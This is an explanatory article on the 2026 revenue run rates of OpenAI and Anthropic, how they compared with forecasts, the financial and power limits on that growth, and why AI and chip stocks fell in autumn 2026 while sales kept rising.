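Revenue has grown faster than the supply of chips. Companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) added up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

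The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic accelerated on a logarithmic axis, but OpenAI's own growth slowed. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had a run rate of $9 billion, which leaves $21 billion of the total for OpenAI. By August OpenAI had passed $40 billion, growing about 8% a month, down from about 13% a month in the last months of 2025. Anthropic reached a reported $65 billion by the end of July, growing about 33% a month. The total sped up because the smaller company grew much faster and became the larger one. You and Bye point out that some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking its rival, which is why they prefer the combined figure.

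Forecasters had expected slower growth. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, expected the total to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies were at $100 billion by July. Even in the scenario *AI 2027*, widely regarded as aggressive, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually at around $65 billion.

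Todd's own median forecast erred the other way, at $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year. He concedes that this may prove too high, which is consistent with the autumn figures. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion as of October 31, according to a company filing with the US securities regulator cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts OpenAI at $50 billion. The combined $131 billion would have to grow 31% a month in November and December to reach $225 billion.

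Anthropic's growth from July to October averaged 7.6% a month, less than a quarter of its pace over the first seven months of the year, but the rate was not steady. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a one-month surge reported in the filing and the company's warning that growth may slow sharply.

Run rates are also unreliable data for fitting a curve. Mills's correction cut the figure earlier reports had given for OpenAI by $20 billion, or more than a quarter. A run rate annualizes revenue from one month or quarter, so one unusually good month can raise it by billions. Companies may also define it differently.

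### Money, electricity and customers

Of the limits on this growth described in the sources, finance is the nearest. Through most of the boom, the large cloud companies paid for data centres out of their own earnings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 finding that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Past that point, spending can grow faster than earnings only if the companies use up savings, borrow or sell shares, and the last two depend on lenders and investors staying willing to fund them.

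Anthropic has signed contracts that depend on its revenue growing. EconoTimes reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year until then, the company would take in about $340 billion, so it needs to grow to meet these commitments even before it pays for staff or anything else. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year.

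Electricity is a harder limit but a more distant one. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. If the figure is 30 gigawatts, the number of chips keeps growing 1.6-fold a year and power per chip stays the same, AI would need as much electricity in roughly ten years as the whole world generates today, about 3,500 gigawatts on average. Growth will have to slow well before that, and local grids can limit it sooner because a data centre needs its power in one place.

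Weak demand is not yet limiting revenue growth. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When supply is the constraint, sellers can charge more or earn more from each chip, so revenue can outgrow computing capacity for a while, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so the company's revenue had not far outgrown its computing power by then.

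### A fall in share prices while sales were rising

AI companies' shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, reported that the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters (November 2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, cited worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Sales had not fallen comparably, and Anthropic's run rate rose in October.

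A share price can fall sharply without any drop in sales because it depends on growth many years ahead. If profits grow at a constant rate g and investors want a return of r, the value of a share is next year's payout divided by r − g. With r at 8% and g at 5%, the share is worth about 33 times the payout. If investors lower their estimate of g to 4%, it is worth 25 times the payout, a fall of a quarter, even if this year's sales are exactly what they expected.

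The same formula explains why shares in fast-growing companies are volatile. When the growth rate g is close to the discount rate r, small changes in either make a large difference to the price. The effect is smaller when g is well below r. If r is 8% and g is 2%, lowering g by one percentage point reduces the price by 14%. The formula breaks down when g reaches r because the value becomes infinite, so investors who assume a company's current growth rate will last forever can justify any price.

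A fall in share prices is therefore little evidence that sales have stopped growing exponentially, and a rise is little evidence that they will continue to. But share prices can affect sales. After such a fall, a company that sells shares to pay for chips raises 25% less money from the same number of shares, and lenders may charge it more interest. If the price stayed low and the company ordered fewer chips as a result, sales figures would be lower a few quarters later.
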